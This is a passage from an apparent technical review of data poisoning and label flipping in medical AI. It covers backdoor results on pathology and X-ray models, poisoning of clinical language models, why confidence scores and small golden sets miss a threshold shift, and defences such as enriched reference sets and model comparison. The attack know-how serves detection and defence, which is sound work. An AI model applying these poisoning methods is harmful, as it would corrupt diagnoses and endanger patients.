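Neither backdoor succeeded more than 10% of the time in this setup, regardless of how many images were poisoned. The triggers had so little effect that the comparison can't usefully show whether clean data dilutes it.

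Other details of training mattered at least as much as the number or share of poisoned images. The clean-label backdoor succeeded 86% of the time in its original setup, with 500 poisoned images in the full CIFAR-10 training set. Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran a stricter test with the same number of poisoned images in the same dataset, but allowed the attacker only half as large a change to each image. Across three common kinds of network, the average success rate was 1%. In another test, they kept the original attack but normalized the images and added random crops and flips during training, all of which are routine. The success rate again fell to 1%.

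The attacker's knowledge of the model also made a large difference. Success rates for feature collision, the convex polytope attack and the hidden-trigger backdoor all fell below 20% when the attacker had prepared the images on a different kind of network from the developer's. The insider whom Abtahi and colleagues describe would therefore find these attacks hard to carry out, though a plain label flip or a visible patch doesn't require preparation on a matching network.

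### Eight poisoned images of colon tissue

In *BAPLe*, Hanif, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) tested backdoors on pathology images in PLIP and QuiltNet, two large models trained to match such images with written descriptions. These models classify an image by comparing it with a sentence for each class, such as "a histopathology image of" followed by the class name, and picking the closest match.

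The exact wording of the sentence affects the result, so developers often replace it with a few lists of numbers, called a learned prompt, and train only those. This changes about 0.1% of the model's parameters and needs few labeled images. Hanif and colleagues asked whether training so few parameters also makes a backdoor harder to plant.

The experiment used 288 training images from the Kather collection of colon tissue images, 32 from each of its nine classes. Eight were poisoned with a trigger that combined a small patch with noise too faint to see. The PLIP model then assigned images carrying the trigger to the attacker's chosen class 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy on clean images was 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for a model trained without poisoned images, so an ordinary accuracy check would not have detected the attack.

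The attack depends on the trigger, and its success rate was 82.8% with the patch alone. It also gives the attacker more power than data poisoning alone. Hanif and colleagues imagine a hospital that sends a few samples to an outside company and asks for a prompt suited to its task. The company trains the prompt and adjusts the noise together so that each suits the other, which someone who can only alter a hospital's images or labels could not do.

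For comparison, they also tried a plain patch of the *BadNets* type, which is closer to what such an insider could manage. They used the same settings, again with eight poisoned images out of 288 for the Kather collection:

| Model | What training changed | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLIP | The whole model | 89.3% | 93.5% | 93.9% |
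| PLIP | Only the prompt | 60.1% | 90.3% | 90.8% |
| QuiltNet | The whole model | 83.9% | 93.8% | 93.6% |
| QuiltNet | Only the prompt | 15.1% | 89.8% | 89.9% |

A simple visible patch can therefore compromise a pathology model with far fewer than 200 poisoned images, at least when the training set is tiny. But success ranged from 15% to 89% across the four rows, even though the number and share of poisoned images were the same in each. Anyone estimating how many poisoned images an attacker needs would have to specify the model and how developers train it.

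The results were less extreme on two other collections of pathology images, PanNuke and DigestPath. With the whole model retrained, the plain patch succeeded 64% to 78% of the time. On chest X-rays, the full attack by Hanif and colleagues succeeded at least 96.5% of the time with both models they tried. But on one X-ray collection, MIMIC, it lowered one model's clean accuracy from 58.5% to 47.2%, a drop that a developer could hardly miss.

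### A rough test of number against share

Hanif and colleagues varied both the poisoning rate and the size of the training set, though not to compare the two claims. In one series, they kept the 288 colon images and raised the poisoning rate from 1%. In another, they varied the number of images per class from 2 to 32. If they poisoned 5% each time in the second series, as in their main experiments, the two can be lined up by the number of poisoned images that the rates imply:

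| Training images | Poisoning rate | Implied number of poisoned images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 5% | 1 | 0.8% |
| 288 | 1% | 3 | 58.6% |
| 72 | 5% | 4 | 61.3% |
| 108 | 5% | 5 | 93.8% |
| 288 | 2% | 6 | 71.9% |
| 144 | 5% | 7 | 88.7% |
| 288 | 3% | 9 | 95.2% |
| 288 | 5% | 14 | 99.9% |

The share of poisoned images was a poor guide to success, which ranged from almost nothing to almost 100% at a share of 5%. The number of poisoned images implied by the share was a better guide. Three poisoned images among 288 worked about as well as four among 72, although the share was five times smaller. But five among 108 worked better than six among 288, which is consistent with some dilution.

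Of these experiments, this one comes closest to supporting the fixed-count claim with pathology images, but the support is weak. Hanif and colleagues call eight poisoned images out of 288 a rate of 5%, but it is 2.8%, so the real numbers may be little more than half of those in the table. The largest training set was only 16 times the size of the smallest. More images also gave the attacker more data for adjusting the noise and the prompt, which could have raised the success rate by itself. The attack used a trigger, so the results are not evidence about plain label flips.

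### Chest X-rays matched with the wrong text

In *Backdoor Attack on Unpaired Medical Image-Text Foundation Models*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied an attack that uses wrong labels against MedCLIP, a model that learns from chest X-rays and written reports. Few X-ray collections include the original reports, so MedCLIP matches images and texts by label. An X-ray labeled "pneumonia" can be matched with any text about pneumonia, including one about another patient.

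Jin and colleagues argue that this magnifies labeling errors. In a batch of 32 X-rays and 32 texts, where half the texts describe healthy patients, a pneumonia X-ray mislabeled as healthy would match 16 wrong texts instead of one. The researchers flipped the labels of a small share of the X-rays, added a trigger to the same images and continued MedCLIP's training. The trigger was either a small square or a faint change across the whole image.

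On an X-ray collection for diagnosing COVID-19, flipped labels and the square trigger alone succeeded 98% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 75% to 79%, depending on the type of network. On a pneumonia collection, the square trigger succeeded only 34% to 51% of the time. The faint change worked at least 91% of the time on both collections. Most of these success rates rose when the attacker could also retrain the image encoder beforehand to respond strongly to the trigger.

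The evidence that matching by label is to blame is less convincing. In MedCLIP's training formula, the weights of all the texts matched with an image add up to 1, so sixteen wrong texts together have no more influence than one would. Jin and colleagues found that the attack was much weaker with one X-ray per batch and near its peak with four. But MedCLIP learns by comparing the right text with the other texts in the batch, so with only one text it learns nothing, whether the label is right or wrong.

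The study cannot help show whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned images or on their share of the dataset, because Jin and colleagues did not vary the dataset's size. They adjusted the share of poisoned images and the length of training until the attack worked. They give the share as 0.05% in the abstract, 0.5% for the faint trigger and 5% in the conclusion. These figures may refer to different settings, but in a dataset of 10,000 images they would mean 5, 50 and 500 poisoned images.

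The results also don't show what mislabeled X-rays do without a trigger, because Jin and colleagues measured the attack's success only on images that carried one. The results do suggest that ordinary errors could create backdoors by accident, since many medical images already contain marks that look like triggers and many have wrong labels. The wrong labels would have to correlate with a particular mark. In pathology, that might happen if one laboratory marked its slides in an unusual ink and mislabeled many of them, though Jin and colleagues did not test such a case.

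### A hospital that grades too low

*When More Data Is Less Trustworthy* (Vaishnav, 2026) examines mislabeling of prostate biopsies with no trigger. Vaishnav, an independent researcher, published the paper himself without peer review, so it is weak evidence of how such errors behave.

The paper is about federated learning, in which several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their slides. Each hospital trains the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the weights. The usual method, FedAvg, averages these changes and gives hospital k the weight

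wₖ = nₖ / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_K)

where nₖ is its number of samples and K is the number of hospitals. A hospital that supplies 4,000 of 10,000 slides therefore has a weight of 0.4, even if its labels are worse than everyone else's.

Vaishnav used 10,611 biopsies from PANDA, a public collection for prostate cancer grading, and an existing pathology encoder. He divided the biopsies among simulated hospitals and lowered some of the largest hospital's training labels by one grade. Grades run from 0 (no cancer) to 5, so some mild cancers became "no cancer". The labels used to check the model stayed correct. The lowered grades resemble those from a hospital whose pathologists set a stricter threshold for each grade. One-sided errors like these can move a group of borderline cases across a cutoff.

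He then tested a safeguard that monitors the shared model's errors on the correctly labeled slides. When several error measures leave their normal range, it switches to a method that gives the largest hospital less influence. With 15 repetitions at each level, the results were:

| Level of downward shift | Runs in which the safeguard switched | Average change in agreement with the correct grades |
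|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 of 15 | −0.0003 |
| 25% | 5 of 15 | +0.001 |
| 35% | 9 of 15 | +0.005 |
| 45% | 11 of 15 | +0.011 |

The last column is in quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and penalizes errors more the further apart the two grades are. Only the gains at 35% and 45% were statistically distinguishable from zero. When Vaishnav raised the grades instead of lowering them, the safeguard switched in only three or four of 15 runs, so it was much less sensitive to errors in that direction.

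These figures measure only how much the safeguard helped, so a small gain could mean either that the wrong labels did little damage or that the safeguard repaired little of the damage they did. The rising number of switches suggests that the errors became easier to see as the shift grew, but it does not show how many patients' results would have changed. The hospitals were also artificial, and Vaishnav says the results do not establish how the method would perform in a real hospital network.

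He also did not add clean data while keeping the number of wrong labels fixed. By the FedAvg formula, the faulty hospital's weight would fall from 0.4 to 0.1 if the other hospitals added 30,000 slides. This might help little, though, for a rare tumor that only the faulty hospital sees.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies held the number of poisoned samples fixed while adding clean pathology slides. The pathology experiments that used a trigger tested small images, and their results may not apply to whole slides. With an attention-based classifier, a trigger on one tile might be enough to change the result for the slide, or the classifier might never learn to attend to that tile. How many poisoned slides it takes to create a backdoor in a slide-level classifier is therefore still unknown.

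A direct test could start with 1,000 labeled slides, a fixed number of them poisoned, and add clean slides until there are 10,000. It would compare a distinctive trigger with plain label flips in a borderline group, and would test the effect of adding clean slides that resemble the flipped ones separately from adding slides that do not. If the toy arithmetic is right, the trigger should keep working in every case, while the flips should lose their effect only when the new slides resemble the flipped ones.

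The model would also have to make the same number of passes through every dataset, as in the experiments on photographs, because stopping after a fixed number of updates could itself weaken the attack.

PANDA has enough biopsies to test a tenfold increase. Once an encoder has processed them, researchers can retrain a small classifier many times with little computation.

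## Why confidence scores and golden sets can miss the shift

Before releasing a retrained classifier, a developer usually checks its confidence scores, its accuracy on slides kept out of training, and its results on a golden set, a fixed collection of slides with trusted labels used to test every version. All three checks can miss the effect of a few dozen flipped labels among the borderline slides in the training data.

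### Confidence and calibration

In the earlier example, 40 flipped labels among 10,000 lowered the scores of 200 similar borderline slides from 0.60 to 0.40, below the 0.50 threshold.

Confidence usually means the probability a classifier assigns to its own answer, which is the score for a positive result and 1 minus the score for a negative one. After the label flips, the classifier goes from 60% confident that these slides are cancer to 60% confident that they are benign, so a developer who tracks average confidence, or the number of low-confidence slides, sees no change.

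The match is exact only because the example uses 40 flips. With 30 flips, the score is 0.45 and confidence drops to 55%. With 60 flips, the score is 0.30 and confidence rises to 70%, so heavier poisoning can raise the classifier's confidence above its level with correct labels.

A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the slides it scores 0.8 are positive. To check this, developers group held-out slides by score and compare each group's average score with the share labeled positive, so the result depends on who supplied the labels.

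Suppose someone changed the labels in a hospital's database before the developers split the slides into training and held-out sets. Both sets then contain the same kind of errors. In a held-out set of 1,000 slides, the band has about 20, of which 12 (60%) are cancers. Four of those 12 are labeled "benign", so only 8 of the 20 slides, or 40%, are labeled cancer. The poisoned classifier gives slides in the band a score of 0.40, so its calibration looks perfect.

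Measured accuracy also stays the same, at 12 out of 20. The old classifier called all 20 slides cancer, which matched 12 of the correct labels. The new one calls all 20 benign, which matches 12 of the altered labels. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between score and label, is 0.24 for the band in both cases.

The AUC can miss the change even when the labels are correct, because it depends only on how the classifier ranks the slides. If no other slides score between 0.40 and 0.60, moving the band from one end of that range to the other changes neither the ranking nor the AUC.

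Wrong labels in the tuning set move only the cutoff, so checking the scores alone cannot reveal them. The same labels inflate the developers' own sensitivity figure, so that figure does not help either.

### What correct labels reveal

With correct labels on the held-out slides, the damage from the 40 training flips becomes measurable, but some measures show far more of it than others. The 10,000-slide example has 3,000 cancers and 7,000 benign slides. On new slides in the same proportions, the changes would be:

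| Measure | What changes | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 120 of 3,000 cancers newly missed | −4.0 points |
| Specificity | 80 of 7,000 benign slides newly correct | +1.1 points |
| Accuracy | 40 more errors overall in 10,000 | −0.4 points |

Accuracy barely falls because the 80 benign slides that the classifier now gets right offset most of the 120 cancers it now misses. A developer would struggle to notice the 0.4-point drop because, if accuracy is about 95%, it varies by about 0.7 points from one random set of 1,000 slides to the next.

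Comparing the two versions slide by slide does not help much if the developer counts all errors equally. In a set of 1,000 slides, about 12 results change from right to wrong and 8 from wrong to right, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. Among the cancers, however, all 12 changes are from detected to missed.

Average calibration error also barely changes. Among slides that now score 0.40, 60% show cancer, so the score is 20 percentage points too low. But these slides are only 2% of the total, so they add 0.4 points to the average error.

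### When the test labels share the mistake

In one skin-cancer study, the test labels repeated the errors in the training labels. *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification* (Hekler, Kather and colleagues, 2020) used 804 close-up images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half moles according to biopsies. About 21 dermatologists also judged each image by eye, and their majority verdict provided a second set of labels. The majority was wrong about 141 melanomas and 136 moles, or 34% of the images.

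The researchers trained a common type of image network on each set of labels and tested both versions against both sets. They used 384 of the images for testing, kept each lesion's images out of training when they tested on it, and repeated the experiment ten times. The average accuracies were:

| Labels used for training | Tested against dermatologists' labels | Tested against biopsies |
|---|---|---|
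| Dermatologists' | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

A developer who had only the dermatologists' labels would have measured an accuracy of 75.0% and had no sign that the true figure was 64.2%. They would also have chosen the wrong model, because the network trained on biopsies scores 10.5 points lower on those labels even though it is 9.6 points more accurate.

The network agreed with the dermatologists' labels on 75% of the test images, which random labeling errors could not explain. The dermatologists were right on 65% of the images, and the network's true accuracy was 64.2%. If their mistakes had been unrelated, they would have agreed only about 54% of the time, so the network must have learned many of the dermatologists' mistakes.

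The errors in this study were unintentional, far more common than in the 40-flip example, and almost evenly split between melanomas and moles. The lesions were also harder than average to classify, since doctors had found all of them suspicious enough to biopsy. Hekler and colleagues tested only one kind of network, and they measured accuracy rather than calibration. The study is good evidence that shared labels can hide errors, but it didn't test the argument about calibration, which rests on arithmetic.

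### Medical language models that pass their tests

Two experiments with language models show other ways a test can miss poisoning. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 preprint, Das, Tariq and colleagues tried to make BioGPT, a language model trained on biomedical text, put words they had chosen into answers about breast cancer care. For example, they wanted it to recommend mesna, which protects the bladder during some kinds of chemotherapy, instead of Tylenol for pain. They fine-tuned the model on fluent answers that contained such words, then compared its output with that of clean models.

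The results for a version of BioGPT that had already learned from breast cancer notes were:

| Measure | What it reflects | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | Fluency | 38.7 | 22.1 |
| Coherence | Similarity in meaning between question and answer | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| MAUVE | General resemblance to reference text | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| ROUGE | Words shared with the correct answer | 1.00 | 0.73 |

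Das and colleagues conclude that it is extremely difficult to tell poisoned models from clean ones using standard metrics. Their results support this for three of the four metrics, but ROUGE fell substantially. It also fell, from 0.85 to 0.69, when they poisoned a version that had not learned from the notes. Some of that drop may reflect a change in writing style, because they did not include a clean model fine-tuned on the same kind of answers in the comparison.

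Perplexity did not reveal the attack because a fluent answer can still recommend the wrong drug. Similarly, confidence scores do not reveal a threshold shift because a model can be confident in a wrong diagnosis. ROUGE worked better than perplexity because it compares the answer with a correct one.

Even a test with correct answers can miss poisoning if few of its questions cover the poisoned material. Alber, Yang and colleagues reported a possible case in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They planted false medical information in a popular training dataset and found that even a small amount could produce harmful models, according to AHRQ PSNet's summary, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the medical center where part of the team works, puts that amount at as little as 0.001% of the training data and says the most popular open-source benchmarks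 failed to detect the poisoned models.

At that level, according to TechSpot, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Unpoisoned models make mistakes too, so this figure does not show how many errors the poisoning caused. The benchmarks probably missed the poisoning because their questions covered medicine broadly, while the false information concerned particular topics. Similarly, a random set of slides covers all tissue, while the flipped labels affect one band. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where poisoned data did not markedly lower scores on medical benchmarks.

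The study by Alber and colleagues does not settle whether the number or the share of poisoned samples matters. The researchers estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This estimate keeps the poisoned share at about 0.001%, so it assumes the attacker must add more articles as the dataset grows. That is reasonable for false medical claims, because ordinary medical text contradicts them.

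### How many cancers a golden set needs

A golden set can reveal the shift in the 10,000-slide example only if it includes cancers from the band, which make up 4% of all cancers. If it contains 30 cancers chosen at random, the probability that none comes from the band is

0.96³⁰ = 0.29

Even if every label is correct, a golden set of this size has a 29% chance of containing no affected cancers. If the developer chooses only clear-cut cases, it will contain none.

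Labels are most trustworthy where experts agree, which gives developers a reason to build golden sets from clear-cut cases. But the German melanoma panel described earlier was rarely unanimous about non-invasive melanomas, so a golden set limited to unanimous cases would leave out most of the lesions whose results are easiest to shift.

A developer could follow published advice in good faith and still exclude the band from the test set. *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) tells developers to include unusual tissue if the software will encounter it in use. It also says that some images are too ambiguous to be suitable, and that the boundary between suitable and unsuitable images is usually fuzzy.

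Even after finding an affected cancer, the developer has to distinguish a real fall in sensitivity from bad luck. Suppose the classifier caught 98% of cancers before the flips and catches 94% afterwards. The developer raises an alarm if the classifier misses so many cancers in the golden set that one with 98% sensitivity would miss at least that many no more than 5% of the time. The test's power is the probability that it raises the alarm when sensitivity has fallen, and researchers often aim for 80%.

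The usual approximation for the number of cancers needed is

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% power. For a fall from 98% to 94%, this gives

n = [(0.230 + 0.200) / 0.04]² ≈ 116

The approximation is slightly optimistic when misses are this rare. An exact calculation gives about 130 cancers, with an alarm at six misses.

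Detecting a smaller shift takes a much larger golden set. The mislabeled tuning set lowered sensitivity from 98% to 96.5%, and detecting that drop takes about 660 cancers. If 30% of the slides are cancers, as in the 10,000-slide example, that means about 2,200 slides, compared with about 390 for the larger shift.

A network that memorizes its labels could be even harder to catch. The flips would turn only about a fifth of the band negative, so the network would miss 24 more of the 3,000 cancers rather than 120, and sensitivity would fall only 0.8 points, from 98% to 97.2%. A golden set would need about 2,100 cancers to detect that drop.

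Developers can do better by running the old and new versions on the same slides. If they investigate every cancer that the old version caught and the new one misses, a random sample of 40 cancers is enough for an 80% chance of seeing at least one from the band. This check also produces false alarms, because retraining with correct labels moves some borderline slides across the threshold too. One newly missed cancer is therefore weak evidence that anything is wrong with the data.

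### The set sizes that guidelines ask for

The best-known number in pathology validation is much smaller than these. *Validating Whole Slide Imaging Systems for Diagnostic Purposes in Pathology* (Evans, Brown and colleagues, 2022), the current guideline of the College of American Pathologists, recommends at least 60 cases for one application, such as ordinary stained sections, and another 20 to cover further applications, such as special stains.

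This guideline is for pathologists who read scans instead of glass slides, and it excludes automated image analysis. Its 60-case minimum comes from studies that compared the same pathologist's diagnoses from a scan and from the glass slide. Agreement averaged about 95%, and using more than 60 cases did not change it. Those studies are a sensible basis for checking whether scans are good enough to read, but they do not show that 60 cases can detect a four-point fall in a classifier's sensitivity. Evans and colleagues also say they do not intend 60 as a rigid number.

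Laboratories have applied the 60-case minimum to AI anyway. The College of American Pathologists' *How to Validate AI Algorithms in Anatomic Pathology*, a 2019 teaching case, says that neither the College nor US federal laboratory rules set a number of specimens for validating AI. It then applies the 60-case minimum by analogy, although the laboratory in its worked example uses 200 cervical biopsies. *Digital pathology structure and deployment in Veneto* describes an Italian regional network that applies the 60-case rule to its whole digital system, including its AI tools.

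If 30% of the slides in a random set are cancers, the chance of including no cancer from the band is:

| Slides in the set | Cancers | Chance that none is from the band |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 18 | 48% |
| 100 | 30 | 29% |
| 200 | 60 | 9% |
| 390 | 117 | 0.8% |

A classifier can pass a test on a small golden set even when its true sensitivity is below the pass mark. The laboratory in the teaching case requires a sensitivity of 95%. If it tested a classifier with a true sensitivity of 94% on 60 cancers, the classifier would miss three or fewer, and so pass, about half the time. A classifier whose sensitivity had fallen from 98% to 96.5% would pass even if the laboratory measured its sensitivity perfectly.

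Some hospitals use larger sets. *Working out AI validation and implementation* (Albert, 2025) reports that the University of Texas Medical Branch tested prostate software on 318 slides, 104 of them malignant. The software rated 91% of the malignant slides as having a high probability of cancer and the rest as medium, which the hospital counted as 100% sensitivity. If those 104 slides were a random sample, this would be strong evidence of high sensitivity, because software with a true sensitivity of 94% would catch all 104 only about once in 600 tests.

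However, the department's interim chair and his colleagues did not choose the slides at random. They picked a representative mix, including small cancers, rare variants and benign tissue that resembles cancer, and the chair reviewed every diagnosis himself. Such a set may well be harder than routine work, but nobody can calculate its statistical power without knowing how many slides come from the affected group. Because "medium" counts as a detection, a group of cancers could also drop from high to medium without changing the 100% figure.

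Newer guidance relies less on a single number. *Recommendations for Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning in Pathology* (Hanna, Olson and colleagues, 2024), a concept paper from the College, notes that laboratories had no formal guidelines for validating such systems. It recommends sample size calculations and continuous monitoring, according to CAP Today's *Pathology informatics selected abstracts*. By December 2025, Albert reports, the College was preparing an AI guide to submit to a journal in 2026. The Digital Pathology Association has since issued recommendations that match the amount of validation to the clinical risk. Their lead author mentions no minimum number of cases in an interview with Allerton (2026) in *Is Your Pathology AI Really Ready?*.

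Calculating a sample size is better than using a minimum borrowed from elsewhere, but the result depends on how large a fall the laboratory wants to detect. A laboratory that plans only for a ten-point fall may still choose a set too small to detect the shift in the example.

Comparing a model's output with its earlier output reveals only changes that happened in between. Albert describes a center at the University of Pittsburgh that checks whether its models have drifted from their original output, and aims to rerun some of them on a fixed labeled set at least every six months. If a model was trained on bad labels before the center received it, its original output already contains the error, and a locked model will repeat it on every run. Checking the output against the set's labels could expose the error, but only if the set contains enough of the affected cancers.

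### What ordinary checks do catch

The failures above come largely from test sets that are too small, too selective or labeled by the same people as the training data. In a random set of 2,000 slides with 600 cancers and independent, correct labels, the 40 flips would raise the expected number of missed cancers from 12 to 36, an increase that chance would almost never produce.

Homeyer and colleagues recommend much of what such a test needs. The test set should come from different clinical sites than the training images and be labeled by several observers from different hospitals or laboratories. Its size should depend on the precision developers need. For example, estimating a sensitivity of 98% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 190 cancers.

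Typical recent studies reportedly tested thousands of slides from hundreds of patients. Many of those test sets should be large enough to detect a four-point fall. However, errors on slides from the same patient are likely to be correlated, so a thousand slides from a hundred patients provide less evidence than a thousand from different people.

Even a large golden set can miss a serious failure in a small group. Homeyer and colleagues warn that software with good average results can perform more than 20% worse on some subsets, and they recommend making each relevant subset large enough to test separately. A developer who sampled at random would need about 750 cancers to get 30 from the band. Collecting band cases deliberately would take far fewer slides, but someone would first have to recognize that the band should be tested separately.

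Ordinary checks also work well against flips scattered across the whole dataset. In the earlier example, 300 random flips mislabeled one in ten of the 3,000 cancers. A clear cancer that used to score 0.98 would then score about 0.88. Even a golden set of 30 clear-cut cancers would show this, because nearly every score would drop by about 0.10, lowering the average confidence. A network that memorized its labels might stay confident but would miss about three of the 30.

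Pushing the borderline band down to the threshold would take 500 scattered label flips, which would also lower the scores of clear cancers to about 0.82. With 40 flips inside the band, those scores stay at 0.98.

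## Which further checks could find it, and what regulators ask

Ordinary tests can miss the 40 flipped labels because borderline slides are rare and because the same people often label both the training and test data. Better checks would test borderline slides directly, compare models, or trace each label's source. In the running example, the flips lower the scores of 200 borderline slides, 120 of them cancers, from 0.60 to 0.40.

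### A reference set with more borderline slides

Developers can add borderline slides to the golden set. Suppose they add 50 correctly labeled slides from the band, 30 cancerous and 20 benign. A classifier trained on correct labels calls all 50 positive, while the poisoned one calls all 50 negative and misses all 30 cancers.

This check works even without an earlier version to compare with. The poisoned classifier gives each of the 50 slides a score of 0.40, which implies that about 20 are cancers. If the scores were right, a set with 30 or more cancers would occur only about three times in a thousand.

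A network that memorizes its labels is harder to catch, because the flipped labels make it classify only some of the cancers in the band as negative. Testing it on about 40 cancers from the band would still give an 80% chance of detecting the change. A random sample would need about 2,100 cancers for the same chance.

The labels are the expensive part of the check because they have to come from extra stains, a second biopsy or the patient's later history. A second group of pathologists reading the same stained slides may share the first group's habits, and those slides alone cannot settle these cases.

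The band makes up 2% of routine slides, so finding 50 of them by random search would mean checking about 2,500. Developers can shorten the search by checking only slides that the current classifier scores between 0.30 and 0.70, a range that includes the band both before and after the flips. Heavier poisoning could move the band out of this range, since 80 flips would lower its score to 0.20.

An enriched set also fails if it omits the affected kind of tissue, or if the person who altered the training labels can edit the reference labels too. Because an enriched set contains so many hard cases, developers need a separate random set to estimate sensitivity in routine use.

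### Comparing a new version with an old one

If the developer reviews every result that changed, the slide-by-slide comparison described earlier needs no labels at first, so wrong labels cannot hide the change.

Suppose ordinary retraining moves 1% of slides across the threshold, half in each direction. In 1,000 routine slides, five results would change from negative to positive and five from positive to negative. The label flips would also change about 20 slides in the band from positive to negative, bringing that total to 25. If both directions were equally likely, chance would produce a split at least that uneven toward negative about once in 6,000 comparisons.

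A pathologist would then examine 25 slides instead of 1,000, and could notice that 20 of them look alike. The check mainly requires computing time and this short review. However, an uneven split can have a good explanation, such as corrected training labels or a deliberately higher cutoff. The comparison shows only that the classifier has changed, so someone still has to find out which version is right.

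Comparing a new version of the model with the previous one shows nothing if both learned from the same bad labels. It can also miss errors that build up slowly. If 10 wrong labels entered the band before each of four retrainings, the band's score would fall from 0.60 to 0.55, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40, but the results would change at only one of those steps. Comparing both scores and results with the same early version each time would reveal the whole drop.

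The predetermined change control plans described earlier would be a natural place to commit to such a comparison. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans on August 18, 2025, according to the National Law Review.

### Monitoring disagreement among different models

Abtahi and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea, based on a framework called MEDLEY. A hospital would run several different models on each case, including older versions and models from other vendors, and show clinicians where the models disagree instead of merging the answers into one. The hospital would first measure how often this happens in normal operation, then look for unusual increases, especially in one group of patients or near one decision boundary.

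Suppose a hospital's classifier and another vendor's normally disagree on 4% of slides, and both call every slide in the band positive. After the label flips, they also disagree on the slides in the band. In 1,000 slides, disagreements rise from about 40 to 60, a larger increase than chance would usually produce.

But good models are already most likely to disagree on borderline slides. If the other vendor's model labels half the band positive and half negative, the two models disagree on half the band before the flips and on the other half afterwards. The number of disagreements stays the same, and only their direction changes. A hospital would therefore need to record which model labeled a slide "cancer", as well as how often the two differed.

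The source of each model's labels matters more than its architecture. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that when models with different architectures agree with one another but differ from older versions, the change is probably legitimate. That could be wrong if the labels are poisoned, because new models trained on the same altered database would all learn the same error and agree.

Abtahi and colleagues label every MEDLEY configuration in their paper "unvalidated" and say that nobody has assessed the computing costs or clinical feasibility. They also do not know how many false alarms clinicians would face.

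Their estimates of how long detection takes are also uncertain. Besides the 6 to 12 months mentioned earlier, they give 12 to 24 months or more in their conclusion and more than a year for the pathology classifier shared by several hospitals. All of these figures are based on expert judgment. In the toy example, a laboratory that ran both models on 100 slides a day would reach 1,000 slides in ten working days. The delay therefore depends heavily on whether anyone is monitoring and whether monitoring began before the poisoning.

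Abtahi and colleagues also recommend models whose outputs must obey known medical constraints. Their example is Dynasmile, dental software that reduces a video of a smile to 13 facial landmarks and eight measurements, so that an anatomically impossible result would stand out. This would not help detect a threshold shift, because scores of 0.40 and 0.60 are both possible.

### Re-reviewing slides where the model and label disagree

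Pathologists can also re-read the slides on which a model disagrees with the label. They should do this blind, without seeing the label or the model's answer, so that neither influences them.

Two studies show that reviewing cases where a model disagrees with the label can find real errors. In *A deep learning model to triage and predict adenocarcinoma on pancreas cytology* (2023), Sohn, Miller and colleagues used scans of pancreatic cells that doctors had collected with a thin needle. They split the data in ten different ways, each time testing a model on cases kept out of its training. They then examined cases that the model scored as probable cancer but that were labeled negative.

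Of 1,805 test cases, 14 (0.8%) turned out to be cancers that were mislabeled when the researchers assembled the dataset. In three of them, the suspicious cells formed a tiny group that a tired reader could easily overlook. The true error rate could be higher than 0.8%, because Sohn and colleagues report only mislabeled cancers, not other labeling errors.

In the colorectal study by Neto and colleagues, the blind review of 81 disputed slides overturned 22 labels, or 27%. The pathologists re-read only 9% of the test set, so this method finds errors in clear cases with little extra reading.

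Reviewing only confident disagreements, as in the pancreas study, is much weaker for borderline slides. After the corrections, Neto and colleagues' model still disagreed with 59 of the 900 labels. When they excluded the 16% of slides on which the model was least confident, its accuracy on the rest was 97.27%, which implies about 21 disagreements. So nearly two-thirds of the disagreements were among the excluded slides, and such a review would have skipped many of them.

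A more serious problem is that the poisoned classifier classifies the whole band as benign, so its output matches the 40 flipped labels. It conflicts only with the labels of the 80 cancers that are still labeled correctly, so those slides go to review.

The reviewers may then make things worse. Experts often disagree about such slides, even with their own earlier diagnoses. Suppose the reviewers have only the stained tissue and call 60% of the band's slides cancer, without being able to tell which ones really are. If developers replace the labels with the reviewers' answers and retrain the classifier, the results depend on which slides went to review:

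| How developers choose slides | Band slides reviewed | Flipped labels among them | Band's score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreements with the poisoned classifier | 80 labeled "cancer" | 0 | 0.24 |
| Disagreements with a clean earlier version | 120 labeled "benign" | 40 | 0.76 |
| The whole band | 200 | 40 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the reviewers relabel 32 real cancers as benign. In the second, they relabel 72 slides as cancer, but 48 of those are benign, so the score ends up too high. Reviewing the whole band restores the correct score even though many labels are still wrong, because the errors in the two directions balance. This works only if the reviewers label about the right share of the slides as cancer. Extra stains or other independent evidence would avoid that assumption but cost more per slide.

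### Statistical label-error detection

Software can look for suspicious labels. It usually splits the data into parts, scores each slide with a model that was not trained on it, and flags labels that are unlikely given the score.

One common method, confident learning, sets a separate cutoff for each class. It flags a slide labeled "benign" if its cancer score is at least as high as the average for slides labeled "cancer". In the example, if clear cancers score 0.98, that average is about 0.96. The method therefore flags a clear cancer whose label was flipped, but it misses the 40 flips in the band, because those slides score 0.40 and would score only 0.60 even with a clean model.

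Lowering the flagging threshold far enough to include the borderline band would flag all 120 of its slides labeled "benign", of which 80 really are benign. The other 40 are mislabeled, but they look like the 80, so no calculation that uses only the images and labels can separate them. These methods take little compute and are useful for finding scattered mistakes, but finding flipped labels among similar borderline slides requires other information, such as who entered each label.

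### Records of who labeled what

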